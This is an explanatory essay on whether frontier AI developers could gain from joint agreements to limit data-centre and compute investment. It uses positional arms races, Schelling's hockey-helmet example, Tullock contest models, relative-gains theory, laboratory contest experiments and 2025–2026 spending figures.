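# Agreements to limit competitive AI investment when payoffs depend on rank

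## Why rivals spend more than they would like when rank decides the reward

A restraint agreement is a joint commitment by rivals to spend less, build less or move more slowly than they otherwise would. Navies have made such agreements about warships, and sports leagues about players' wages. Some people now want one for artificial intelligence, where a handful of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) are spending very large sums on data centres. The argument for an agreement is that part of this spending only secures a developer's rank. If every developer spent less, each might keep its rank at lower cost, and perhaps with less danger to everyone else. Whether that is right depends largely on how the reward is divided and on what each developer would do if it knew its rivals were holding back.

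Suppose two developers sell similar models to the same customers. One adds a data centre, trains a better model and takes some of the other's business. The other adds a data centre of the same size and wins the business back. Both have now paid for a data centre, but they split the customers as before. Their reward is a relative payoff, meaning it depends on how each competitor compares with the others, not only on what it achieves in absolute terms.

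Real developers do compare themselves in this way. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI told its investors in April 2026 that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, against an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, and that its lead was growing. Anthropic had recently arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027. Both companies cited customer demand, which would justify some of the building even without a rival, and neither said that it was building because the other had. The story of the two data centres therefore illustrates how rivals' investments can cancel out, but how much of the actual investment does so is an empirical question.

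### Positional goods and positional arms races

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never defined it precisely. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some years. Hirsch's examples are Old Master paintings, land by the sea and leadership jobs. Economic growth cannot add much to the supply of these goods, so as people get richer they bid against one another for the same stock.

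Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, gave the word a different meaning. He calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. A beach is positional for Hirsch but not obviously for Frank, since its owner can enjoy the sea without comparing it with anything. Houses in general are positional for Frank, because a house counts as large only beside other houses, but not for Hirsch, because builders can keep adding them. First place in any ranking is positional in both senses, since its value depends on comparison and there is only one first place however much everyone spends.

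Both meanings of "positional" matter for AI. "The most capable model" is positional in either sense, but a site with a spare grid connection is positional only in Hirsch's. Tyssedal infers that wasteful competition can occur without any concern for status. A developer indifferent to prestige would still have to outbid its rivals for a scarce site.

When rewards depend on relative performance, rivals keep escalating investments that offset one another, a pattern Frank calls a positional arms race. The examples in *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (1998) include advertising wars, steroid use and cram courses for university entrance tests. Frank attributes the pattern to positional externalities, which arise when one person's purchase makes others worse off by changing the standard of comparison. Frank (2004) illustrates this with interview suits in *Does Rising Inequality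 Harm the Middle Class*. If some candidates wear expensive suits, the others look worse by comparison. They can spend as much or accept lower odds of getting the job. If they all spend as much, the odds return to where they started and everyone has paid for an expensive suit.

### Houses, holidays and armaments

People overspend on some of the goods they compare but not on others. Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) illustrates the difference with two imaginary choices. In the first, you can live in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000, or in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is bigger than their neighbours'. In the second, you can have four weeks of holiday while others have six, or two weeks while others have one. Most people choose the four weeks,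 even though others have more.

Rank matters more in housing than in holidays. Each household gives up some leisure to move up in housing, but because they all do so, their ranks stay the same. Everyone ends up with more house and less free time than they would have chosen together. Frank sees the same pattern between two hostile nations. Consuming less than its rival is uncomfortable for a nation, but being less well armed could end its independence, so each shifts money from consumption to weapons and neither becomes safer.

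Frank then adds a condition that is easy to miss. If the nations cared about rank equally in both domains, there would be no arms race, because the attraction of being ahead in weapons would exactly offset the pain of falling behind in consumption. A small model (a sketch of the condition, simpler than Frank's own formal treatment) shows why. Give each rival a budget of 1, of which it puts $x$ into arms and $1-x$ into everything else. Rival $i$, facing rival $j$, receives

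$$v(x_i) + w(1-x_i) + a(x_i - x_j) + b\,[(1-x_i)-(1-x_j)]$$

where $v$ and $w$ are the absolute benefits of arms and of other things, each with diminishing returns, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much rank matters in each. The two rank terms collapse into $(a-b)(x_i-x_j)$. Acting alone, a rival raises $x$ until $v'(x) + (a-b) = w'(1-x)$. Acting together, the two would spend equally, the rank term would vanish, and they would stop where $v'(x) = w'(1-x)$. They overspend on arms only if $a$ is larger than $b$. If the two are equal, the rivals get it right without any agreement, and if $b$ is larger they arm too little.

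For AI, whether the condition holds depends on where the data-centre money would otherwise go. It plausibly holds if the money would go to safety research or shareholders, where a developer's standing against its rivals probably matters less. If developers would instead use it to bid for one another's researchers, $b$ may be about as large as $a$, and a limit on data centres would save very little.

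Even for households, how far the condition holds is disputed. In a critique that Frank answered in 2006, Kashdan and Klein call it a shaky assumption that leisure and government activity are much less positional than the things Frank wants to tax. The holiday question is some evidence against them, but it is hypothetical and covers only one kind of leisure. Frank's evidence from actual spending is a comparison of 181 American school districts in 2000. Frank and two colleagues found that median house prices were about $38,000 higher for each one-unit increase in the ratio of family earnings at the 95th percentile to those in the middle, holding constant median income, the share of retired people and school spending. The effect is large, since average prices were just under $125,000, but it is a correlation, and unequal districts may differ in other ways that raise prices.

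The argument doesn't require envy, which matters if it is to apply to companies. Parents who don't care how big their house is still have to keep up with local house prices, because the better schools are in areas with more expensive houses.

Frank calls the remedy a "positional arms control agreement". Some of these agreements are formal, such as random drug tests for athletes or rules that fix the age at which children start kindergarten. Others are only norms. Students who ostracise "nerds", on this reading, are limiting competition over study hours. Kashdan and Klein also doubt Frank's assumption that voluntary arrangements fail to deal with the problem. These norms seem to support them, although *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* adds that many such norms have recently broken down. For consumer spending, Frank prefers a tax modelled on pollution charges, partly because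 private bargains among so many people are impractical. There are few enough frontier developers that a negotiated limit is at least conceivable for them.

### The hockey helmet

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known example of people wanting a limit that they will not adopt alone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a *Newsweek* report on professional ice hockey, published after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish and that he did it "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that viewers of the local television channel knew he hadn't.

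Hockey players skate without helmets when the choice is theirs, but in secret ballots they almost always favour a helmet rule, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005) that gives no vote counts. The column explains this by rank: a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, which improves his team's chances of winning. Once the other team's players also go without helmets, the chances return to what they were and everyone runs a higher risk of injury.

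What people do under competition is therefore poor evidence of what they would choose jointly. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as NBC DFW reported. That is a reason for Alphabet to spend while its rivals do, but it leaves open whether Alphabet would support a spending limit that applied to all of them.

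The players gave more varied reasons for not wearing helmets than the column did. Some believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, but others mentioned vanity or feared ridicule. A rule works differently on vanity and fear of ridicule, because it changes what wearing a helmet means. Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing a helmet when the league requires it.

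### Two games that look alike from outside

The kind of agreement hockey needs depends on whether a player would take his helmet off again if he knew that everyone else was wearing one. Game theory has a name for each case and defines both in terms of a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only his own, though the equilibrium can be bad for everyone.

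In the example of the two developers, A and B, their customers are worth 10 in total. If the developers are equal, each takes 5. A data centre costs 2, and a developer that builds one alone takes 8 of the 10. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| A builds | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (6 against 5) or builds (3 against 2). The same is true of B, so both build and get 3, when both could have had 5 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaking an agreement to hold back, whatever the other does, so a promise alone would not stop either from building. Schelling thinks such cases require coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way of making each party's choice conditional on everyone else's.

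Now suppose hurried work also creates a risk of accident, which lowers each developer's payoff by 2 whether one or both of them build.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (5 against 4). If B builds, the danger is there whatever A does, so A prefers to build (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both build. This is an assurance game, and with these payoffs each party prefers to hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An agreement to hold back needs no punishment, since neither party gains by breaking it, but each must be able to check that the other is complying.

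The result depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no risk. If the extra risk from a second data centre reduced its builder's payoff by more than 1, holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and the developers would need no agreement.

It is hard to tell from public statements which game developers are playing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads Anthropic's filing for its share sale as making clear that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the industry. That position fits either payoff table, because in both the developer that holds back alone does worst. A developer's behavior when it is confident that its rivals have stopped would distinguish the games, but a company has every reason to promise restraint in that case.

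With more than two rivals, it also matters how many must restrain themselves before they gain from it even though everyone else carries on. Schelling calls the smallest such number $k$. Boat owners who want a lighthouse can gain by paying for it among themselves, however many others use the light for free. Whalers who agree to a quota may be no better off, however many they are, if enough others hunt without limit. Staying out can also become more profitable as more whalers join, since those who join leave more whales. A limit on AI development signed by a few companies looks closer to the whaling case, at least where outsiders can take the customers that the signatories fail to serve.

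### What an agreement could limit, and what it could change

"Slowing down" can refer to at least four limits. An agreement might cap how much money each developer spends in a year. It might cap computing power, measured in chips, gigawatts or the calculations used to train a model. Spending and computing power soon diverge, because better chips provide more computing for the same money. The agreement might instead limit the speed of development, usually called pacing, so that capability grows no faster than safety work can match. A developer whose computing is capped can still speed up with better algorithms, while one that paces its research can still spend heavily to serve customers. Finally, the agreement might limit only when outsiders can use a model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic was offering its new Mythos model only to selected partners. A limit of this kind leaves the developer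 free to use the model itself, including to build the next one.

An agreement may have separate effects on who wins, how much the rivals spend in total, how much danger they create, and how much people outside the agreement benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, joint restraint leaves the customers evenly split and saves the developers a total of 4. If the developers were unequal, the same cut might change who wins. Developers can reduce danger on the same budget by testing for longer, while cutting marketing can lower spending without affecting danger.

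Benefit to outsiders is the easiest of these to forget because neither table includes it. Hardly anyone but the tailors loses when job candidates all give up expensive suits, but when two developers give up two data centres, their customers may get worse models or pay more for them. That loss could exceed the 4 that the developers save. Schelling warns in a footnote that a group's success in disciplining itself is good for the group, which may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly". Two companies fixing prices face the same prisoner's dilemma as two companies trying to avoid a wasteful race, but the public is better off if the price-fixers fail to solve it.

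## What equal cuts do in a contest for a fixed prize

The two developers in the payoff tables could only build or hold back. Real rivals choose how much to invest, and an agreement between them has to set how far each will cut. Economists model that choice as a contest, a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and no one, including the winner, recovers what they spend. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) gives wars, lawsuits, patent races and political lobbying as examples.

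### The Tullock contest

In the version that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A raffle works this way: a person who buys 30 of the 100 tickets wins 30% of the time. If rival $i$ spends $x_i$, all the rivals together spend $X$, and the prize is worth $V$, then rival $i$ can expect a net payoff of

$$\pi_i = \frac{x_i}{X}V - x_i$$

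The formula also applies to a prize, such as a group of customers, that the rivals divide in proportion to their spending.

One more unit of spending raises rival $i$'s chance by $(X-x_i)/X^2$. A rival that cares only about its average winnings keeps spending until the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, which means $V(X-x_i)/X^2 = 1$. If there are $n$ identical rivals, $X = nx_i$, and each spends

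$$x^* = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

The share of the prize's value that the contestants together spend in competing for it is called dissipation. Here it is $(n-1)/n$. For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

With more rivals, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. The total never reaches that value, because a rival that expected to lose money could spend nothing instead.

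This analysis takes $V$ as fixed, so spending determines who gets the prize but not how large it is. If new data centres also bring in customers who would otherwise have bought no AI, a cut loses revenue that the formula leaves out.

### From 25 to 10

Two rivals compete for a prize of 100. Without an agreement, each spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. If both cut their spending to 10, each nets 40 on average, because equal cuts leave their chances of winning unchanged.

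Once one rival has cut its spending to 10, the other does better by spending more than 10. The best response to a rival's spending of $y$ is $\sqrt{Vy}-y$, which is about 21.6 when $y=10$. Spending that amount raises the defector's chance of winning to 68% and its net payoff to about 46.8. The rival that kept the agreement nets only 21.6, less than it did before the agreement.

A promise covering a single contest would therefore fail, much as in the prisoner's dilemma, but repetition can rescue it. Suppose the contest recurs with no known end, and each rival will go back to spending 25 for good after the first breach. A cheat gains 6.8 once and then loses 15 in every later round. Let $\delta$ be what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now, allowing both for impatience and for the chance that no next round takes place. Restraint holds if

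$$\frac{40}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 46.8 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out at $\delta$ of about 0.31 or more. For a cut to any level $c$ above zero, Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2024), in *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, derive the general threshold

$$\bar\delta = \frac{2(\sqrt V - 2\sqrt c)}{3\sqrt V - 2\sqrt c}$$

Rivals must be more patient to sustain larger cuts. Holding spending at 20 requires a $\delta$ of only 0.10, while holding it near zero requires two-thirds, because a rival who cheats could then win almost the whole prize while spending almost nothing. Some restraint is possible for any $\delta$ above zero, so rivals who doubt that they will keep competing for long could at least start with a small cut.

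Agreements are harder to sustain with more rivals. In *Collusion in Large Contests*, Brookins and Jindapon (2024) extend the threshold to $n$ rivals and find that an agreement to spend nothing requires a $\delta$ of at least $n/(n+1)$, or 0.8 for four rivals. By their formula, four rivals who make the same 60% cut as in the example, from 18.75 each to 7.5, need a $\delta$ of at least 0.47, compared with 0.31 for two rivals.

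A company that discounts the future at 10% a year values next year's profit at 0.91 of this year's, well above the threshold of 0.31. But if it also thinks this year's winner may be beyond catching, it should multiply 0.91 by the chance that the contest continues. It then does better to cheat if it thinks the chance of a decisive round is above about two in three. Slow detection also raises the threshold, from 0.31 to 0.56 if a company can cheat for two rounds before its rival notices.

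How luck and the size of the prize affect restraint may depend on the model. Boudreau and Shunda (2015), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, add luck by giving each rival a few free raffle tickets, and examine when the rivals can agree to spend nothing. More luck makes restraint easier, since a cheat can no longer be sure of winning. A larger prize makes it harder. With 0.9 free tickets each, two rivals need a $\delta$ of 0.58 when the prize is 100 and 0.64 when it is 1,000. Adding rivals can make restraint easier or harder. An earlier analysis by Shaffer and Shogren, which kept Tullock's formula and added luck by making the odds less sensitive to spending, found that luck makes restraint harder and that the size of the prize makes no difference. In their model, a cheat wins outright with the smallest possible outlay if everyone else spends nothing, so luck barely changes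 the temptation to cheat and mostly softens the punishment. Boudreau and Shunda's assumption seems closer to AI, where nobody would expect a tiny investment to win a market, and it gives some reason to think that restraint gets harder as the expected prize grows.

### Equal percentages and equal amounts

"Equal cuts" can mean cuts of the same percentage or of the same amount, among other things, and when rivals are unequal these have different effects on who wins. Suppose the leader spends 60 and the follower 40, and each one's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so the leader has a 60% chance. If both cut by the same percentage, the leader's chance stays at 60%. If both cut by 30, they spend 30 and 10, and the leader's chance rises to 75%.

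We can see who gains by comparing two agreements that each cut total spending from 100 to 40, assuming the prize is worth 200 to each competitor.

| | Spending | Leader's chance | Leader nets | Follower nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Each cuts by 60% | 24 and 16 | 60% | 96 | 64 |
| Each cuts by 30 | 30 and 10 | 75% | 120 | 40 |

Under the equal amounts, the follower saves 30 and gives up 15 points of its chance at a prize of 200, which is also worth 30. The leader takes the entire benefit. With any larger prize the follower would be worse off than with no agreement at all. (A common ceiling works differently again, since it restrains the bigger spender first.)

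By OpenAI's figures, it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4, which gave OpenAI 58% of the combined total. If each gave up one gigawatt, OpenAI's share would rise to 69%. An equal percentage cut would keep the shares the same, but the two companies would still have to agree on whether to apply it to 2025 capacity or planned capacity. A cut from planned capacity would preserve most of Anthropic's catching up. The same percentage cut from 2025 capacity would wipe out the growth Anthropic had already arranged, so fast-growing followers have good reason to dislike any formula based on the previous year.

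### When each rival also minds how the other does

So far each rival has cared about the other's spending only because it lowers its own odds. Now let each subtract a fraction $k$ of the other's net payoff from its own, so that rival $i$ maximises $\pi_i - k\pi_j$. Taking a point of winning chance from the other is now worth more, since it both helps $i$ and hurts $j$. The condition for the best level of spending becomes $(1+k)Vx_j/X^2 = 1$, and each spends

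$$x^* = \frac{(1+k)V}{4}$$

At $k=0$ each spends the usual 25. At $k=0.5$ each spends 37.5 and nets 12.5. At $k=1$ each spends 50, so together they spend the whole prize and neither nets anything.

Rivals who waste this much have the most money to gain from an agreement. But at $k=1$ each rival cares only about $\pi_i - \pi_j$. If both cut from 50 to 10, each nets 40 but neither is any further ahead, so neither has a reason to sign. The two differences always add up to zero, so any agreement that pleased one rival would displease the other by the same amount.

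Below $k=1$, both sides still gain from equal cuts, but restraint is harder to sustain as $k$ rises. Raising $k$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the best reply to a rival that spends 10 from 21.6 to 28.7, and increases the minimum $\delta$ needed to hold both at 10 from 0.31 to 0.56. This minimum approaches 1 as $k$ approaches 1.

Rivals can behave this way without feeling spiteful. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, look for behaviour that would survive if contestants who do better than others multiply and the rest die out. When there are few contestants, one can get ahead by hurting the others more than it hurts itself, so selection favours those who act as if $k$ were 1. If investors back whichever company is ahead, something similar could happen among companies, whatever their managers think of competitors.

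Together, such contestants may spend more than the prize is worth. Suppose the odds depend on spending raised to the power of 1.5, so that a small lead in spending buys a larger lead in the odds. (As the power grows, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins.) With two rivals, $k=1$ and a prize of 100, each spends 75 and loses 25 on average. If one dropped out, it would avoid that loss, but the other would win unopposed and net 25. A contestant that cares only about the difference between their payoffs would rather stay level at a loss. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, contrasts this with an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which each contestant settles on one level of spending, where total spending cannot even equal the value of the prize.

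### Relative gains between states

Political scientists long argued about $k$, though usually not in terms of contests. In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists held that states mostly want gains for themselves, and that the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating, which international institutions can help prevent. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may turn down a deal even if nobody would cheat on it, because a partner that gains more may later use the difference against it.

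Grieco wrote a state's utility as its own payoff minus a coefficient, $g$, times the amount by which the partner's payoff exceeds it. The coefficient is larger between old adversaries than between allies, and larger in security than in trade. A coefficient of $g$ is equivalent to a $k$ of $g/(1+g)$, so $g=1$ corresponds to $k=0.5$, and $k$ reaches 1 only if $g$ is infinite. A state with this utility function therefore still welcomes a deal that benefits both sides equally, but balks at lopsided ones.

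Equal percentage cuts between unequal rivals leave the odds unchanged but somewhat favor the leader, who has more to cut. In the example with 60 and 40, a 60% cut gains the leader 36 and the follower 24, so the follower accepts only if its $g$ is below 2. If each side instead cuts by 30, the leader gains 60 and the follower gains nothing, so a follower with any concern for relative gains refuses.

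Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states, but that the obstacle shrinks quickly as the number of states rises. In a simplified version of his reasoning, every state cares only about how far it is ahead of the average of the others, and two states make a deal worth 10 to each. If they are the only two states, neither gets ahead. If there are three, each partner gains 10 while the average of the others rises by 5, so each moves ahead by 5. If there are six, each moves ahead by 8. A state that stays out of such deals falls behind those that make them.

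The argument works well for deals whose benefits stay with the partners, such as trade or shared technology, but poorly for spending cuts, which also benefit rivals who do not cut. Suppose three rivals compete for a prize of 90, and each cares only about being ahead of the average of the others. Each spends 30 and nets nothing. If two cut to 20 and the third stays at 30, the two net 5.7 each and the third nets 8.6. The two are richer but have fallen behind. If all three cut to 20, nobody moves ahead. Having more rivals therefore does not make restraint attractive to those who care only about rank. Rivals with a smaller $k$ gain in either case, and their problem is the ordinary one of keeping the agreement.

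Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), questioned whether $k$ is a preference. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could turn it into a military advantage and benefit from using it. If war would do the partner more harm than good, the gap doesn't hurt them and they can cooperate. On this view $k$ depends on circumstances, and an agreement might lower it by changing them. For AI companies, the comparable question is how much a rival's profit this year would help fund a lead next year that it could use to drive the others out.

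Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the question again in the *American Political Science Review* in 1993 without settling it. The weakest part of Snidal's result seems to be its assumption that a state compares itself with many others at once. A government that compares itself with only one rival is in the two-state case however many states there are, and this arguably describes how the US and Chinese governments view each other's AI programmes. Even then, Grieco's formula allows for an agreement if the two states' benefits are close enough to equal.

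### What people do in laboratory contests

Outsiders can rarely observe how much real contestants spent or how much they valued the prize, so economists have run Tullock contests in the laboratory. These experiments usually have students buy raffle tickets for a small cash prize, and most of the students spend too much.

The experiment by Deck and colleagues closely resembles the repeated contest described above. In its basic version, pairs of students at the University of Alabama competed repeatedly for 1,000 lab dollars, worth $10. After each contest, a die roll gave a five-in-six chance of another in the same series. In theory, a rival who considers only the current contest spends 250 lab dollars. The students could also, in theory, have sustained zero spending, because the chance of another contest was above the required two-thirds. In contests after the first of each series, they spent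 334 on average.

*Information Feedback and Contest Structure in Rent-Seeking Games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) lists 22 earlier versions of the Tullock contest, in which average spending ranged from 68% to 329% of the equilibrium level. Only three were below 100%. The 329% comes from Lim and colleagues, who had groups of nine students compete for a prize of 1,000. Each student spent about 326 for an average one-in-nine chance of winning, so the group spent nearly three times the value of the prize.

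What an agreement could achieve depends partly on why people overspend. Chowdhury and colleagues list mistakes, impulsiveness, enjoyment of winning and concern for relative payoffs among the proposed explanations. Concern for relative payoffs could account for the Alabama result, since a $k$ of about one-third raises equilibrium spending from 250 to 334. It can't account for the groups of nine, because even people who cared only about relative payoffs would together spend no more than the prize in this contest. Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) show in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* that contestants who overestimate the effect of their own spending can together spend more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence always attracts more contestants, but when it is high relative to their number, a further increase lowers what each one spends.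 If error explains most of the excess spending, rivals would save more from a joint limit than the equilibrium figures suggest. They would value the saving less to the extent that they want to beat one another.

Facing the same rival each time seems to lower spending a little, at least in pairs. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021), in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, had 180 students at the University of East Anglia play 25 contests for a prize of 180 tokens, in groups of two or three. Some kept the same opponents throughout, while the computer reshuffled the others after every contest. Average spending per person was as follows.

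| | Equilibrium | Same opponents | Changing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of two | 45 | 53.9 | 58.9 |
| Groups of three | 40 | 59.6 | 56.5 |

Keeping the same opponents produced a statistically significant drop in spending only in the pairs. Baik and colleagues suggest that in a pair you can answer a high bid with a high bid and reward a low one, and the other person knows the response is meant for them. In a group of three, punishing one opponent also punishes the other. Even the pairs who stayed together spent 20% more than equilibrium, so they wasted less but came nowhere near the equivalent of cutting from 25 to 10.

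Pooled experiments don't show the effect of familiar opponents either. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed 39 results from 30 studies and found practically no difference between fixed and changing opponents. The effect in pairs may disappear because the pooled studies mix pairs with larger groups. The data also did not let them give larger studies more weight. They found that people overspent more when they played only once, and that each additional player raised overspending by about a fifth of the equilibrium level. Part of this group-size effect is arithmetical. The equilibrium amount falls as the group grows, but people hardly reduce what they spend, so the same bid counts as a larger excess.

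Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2021), in *Indefinitely repeated contests*, found that people spent less when they expected more rounds to come, as theory predicts, but the difference shrank as they gained experience. An earlier manuscript of the same title had found no such difference. The published version used new data and clearer instructions, so it deserves more weight, but an effect that appears in only one of two versions is probably not large. In early results that Brookins and Jindapon presented for groups of four, people also spent less when another round was more likely, by about 11 tokens with an 80% chance compared with a 50% chance. The equilibrium in that contest is 22.5 tokens, and people started far above it under both conditions.

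Letting rivals see one another's spending can lower or raise it, depending on how they divide the prize. Fallucchi and colleagues put students into groups of three for 60 contests with a prize of 1,000 points. After each contest, some students learned only their own result, while others also saw what their two opponents had spent and earned. When one winner took everything, spending in the last 30 contests was 166% of equilibrium among students who saw only their own result and 113% among those who also saw their opponents'. When the three shared the prize in proportion to spending, it was higher among those who saw their opponents' results, at 119% compared with 98%. This is because students who can see that the highest spender earns the most, which is true as long as the group's total spending is below the prize, tend to copy that student. They drift towards full dissipation by the same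 route as the contestants of Hehenkamp and colleagues, again without acting out of spite.

AI companies' customers look more like a prize that rivals share than one that a single winner takes, so publishing each company's spending might encourage the others to match it. Being first to reach some decisive capability would be closer to a winner-take-all prize, but the finding for that version isn't secure either. Mago and colleagues gave groups of four the same two kinds of feedback and found spending of 194% of equilibrium without information about the others and 189% with it.

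In a follow-up experiment with a single winner, Fallucchi and colleagues let students buy public tickets, which their opponents could see, or private tickets with the same price and odds. The vast majority of the tickets they bought were private. In the last 30 contests, the average group spent 1,196 points competing for a prize of 1,000.

Most of these contests also start afresh each time, whereas a data centre built for one AI model is still there for the next. In another version of the Alabama experiment, the winner of each contest carried three-fifths of its tickets forward to the next one. In theory this should have lowered the pair's total spending from 500 to about 452, because a winner who already holds tickets has less need to buy more. The students' actual total rose by about half, from 669 to 998. They competed harder for an advantage that would last, which is a discouraging sign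 for restraint among companies that carry their computing capacity from one generation of models to the next.

The students in most of these experiments could not talk to one another. They had to infer from bids whether anyone was offering to hold back, so the results are better evidence about tacit understandings than about negotiated agreements. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang allowed conversation in *Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games* (2012), where teams competed for a prize. When people could talk only to their own team, the teams coordinated better, competed more fiercely and earned less. When they could also talk to the opposing team, they competed less destructively and earned more.

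## How much AI investment cancels out

When rivals compete for a fixed prize, any money they save through equal cuts is a clear gain. But AI investment also builds things that people use. A joint cut saves money that would only have offset a rival's spending, but it also gives up some of those useful things.

### The size of the spending

Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Together they plan to spend up to about $740 billion. The four biggest spenders' total in 2024 was just over $200 billion (Goldman, 2026). *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by these four companies and Oracle. The count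 includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not comparable with a year's capital spending.

Much of this money has little to do with the race between frontier developers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest serves cloud customers and other products. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from the cloud companies, so adding their bills to the $740 billion would count the same chips twice.

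A joint cut in investment would save little at first. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put the computing that Anthropic had ordered and largely could not cancel at $518 billion in September 2026. When Anthropic filed publicly for its share sale a month later, its commitments came to about $800 billion, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). If Anthropic signed an agreement tomorrow, it would still owe most of that money. It could leave the chips idle, use them for something the agreement allowed, or rent them out, as SpaceX already does with some of its own capacity.

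### What the developers use it for

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for inference (running finished models to answer users). The share for research and training was larger in 2024. Epoch AI has also broken down total spending, including staff, for three other developers.

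| Share of spending | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Staff and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 38% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, come from their stock-exchange documents. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

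Company accounts are a poor guide to this split. OpenAI reported $19.18 billion of research and development in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, according to TechSpot, which looks far from half and half. But research budgets include salaries, and companies may book the cost of serving free users as marketing. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) had to revise their estimates in *Can AI companies become profitable?* for that reason. Accounts are also hard to compare across companies. When cloud partners sold access to its models, Anthropic counted all of the revenue and paid for the computing. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only a fifth of such revenue and paid for none of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

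Customers now pay for a much larger share of the total than they did. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The cost rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Revenue grew by 45% between those last two quarters, from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion, while the computing bill grew by about 75%. Revenue that covers the bill benefits Anthropic's shareholders, but these figures don't show how much of it would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google.

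### Which parts offset one another

Investment in computing power to answer users' questions is the least likely to cancel out, even when the users come from a rival. If a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic needs more chips and OpenAI needs fewer, and the customer gets an answer either way. The companies waste investment when both keep spare capacity in the hope of winning the same customer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so there seems to be little spare capacity at present. Cutting capacity would therefore lead to higher prices or tighter usage limits quite soon.

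Duplication is more likely in research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to work such as small-scale experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Developers who keep their results secret presumably repeat many of one another's experiments, especially the failed ones, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

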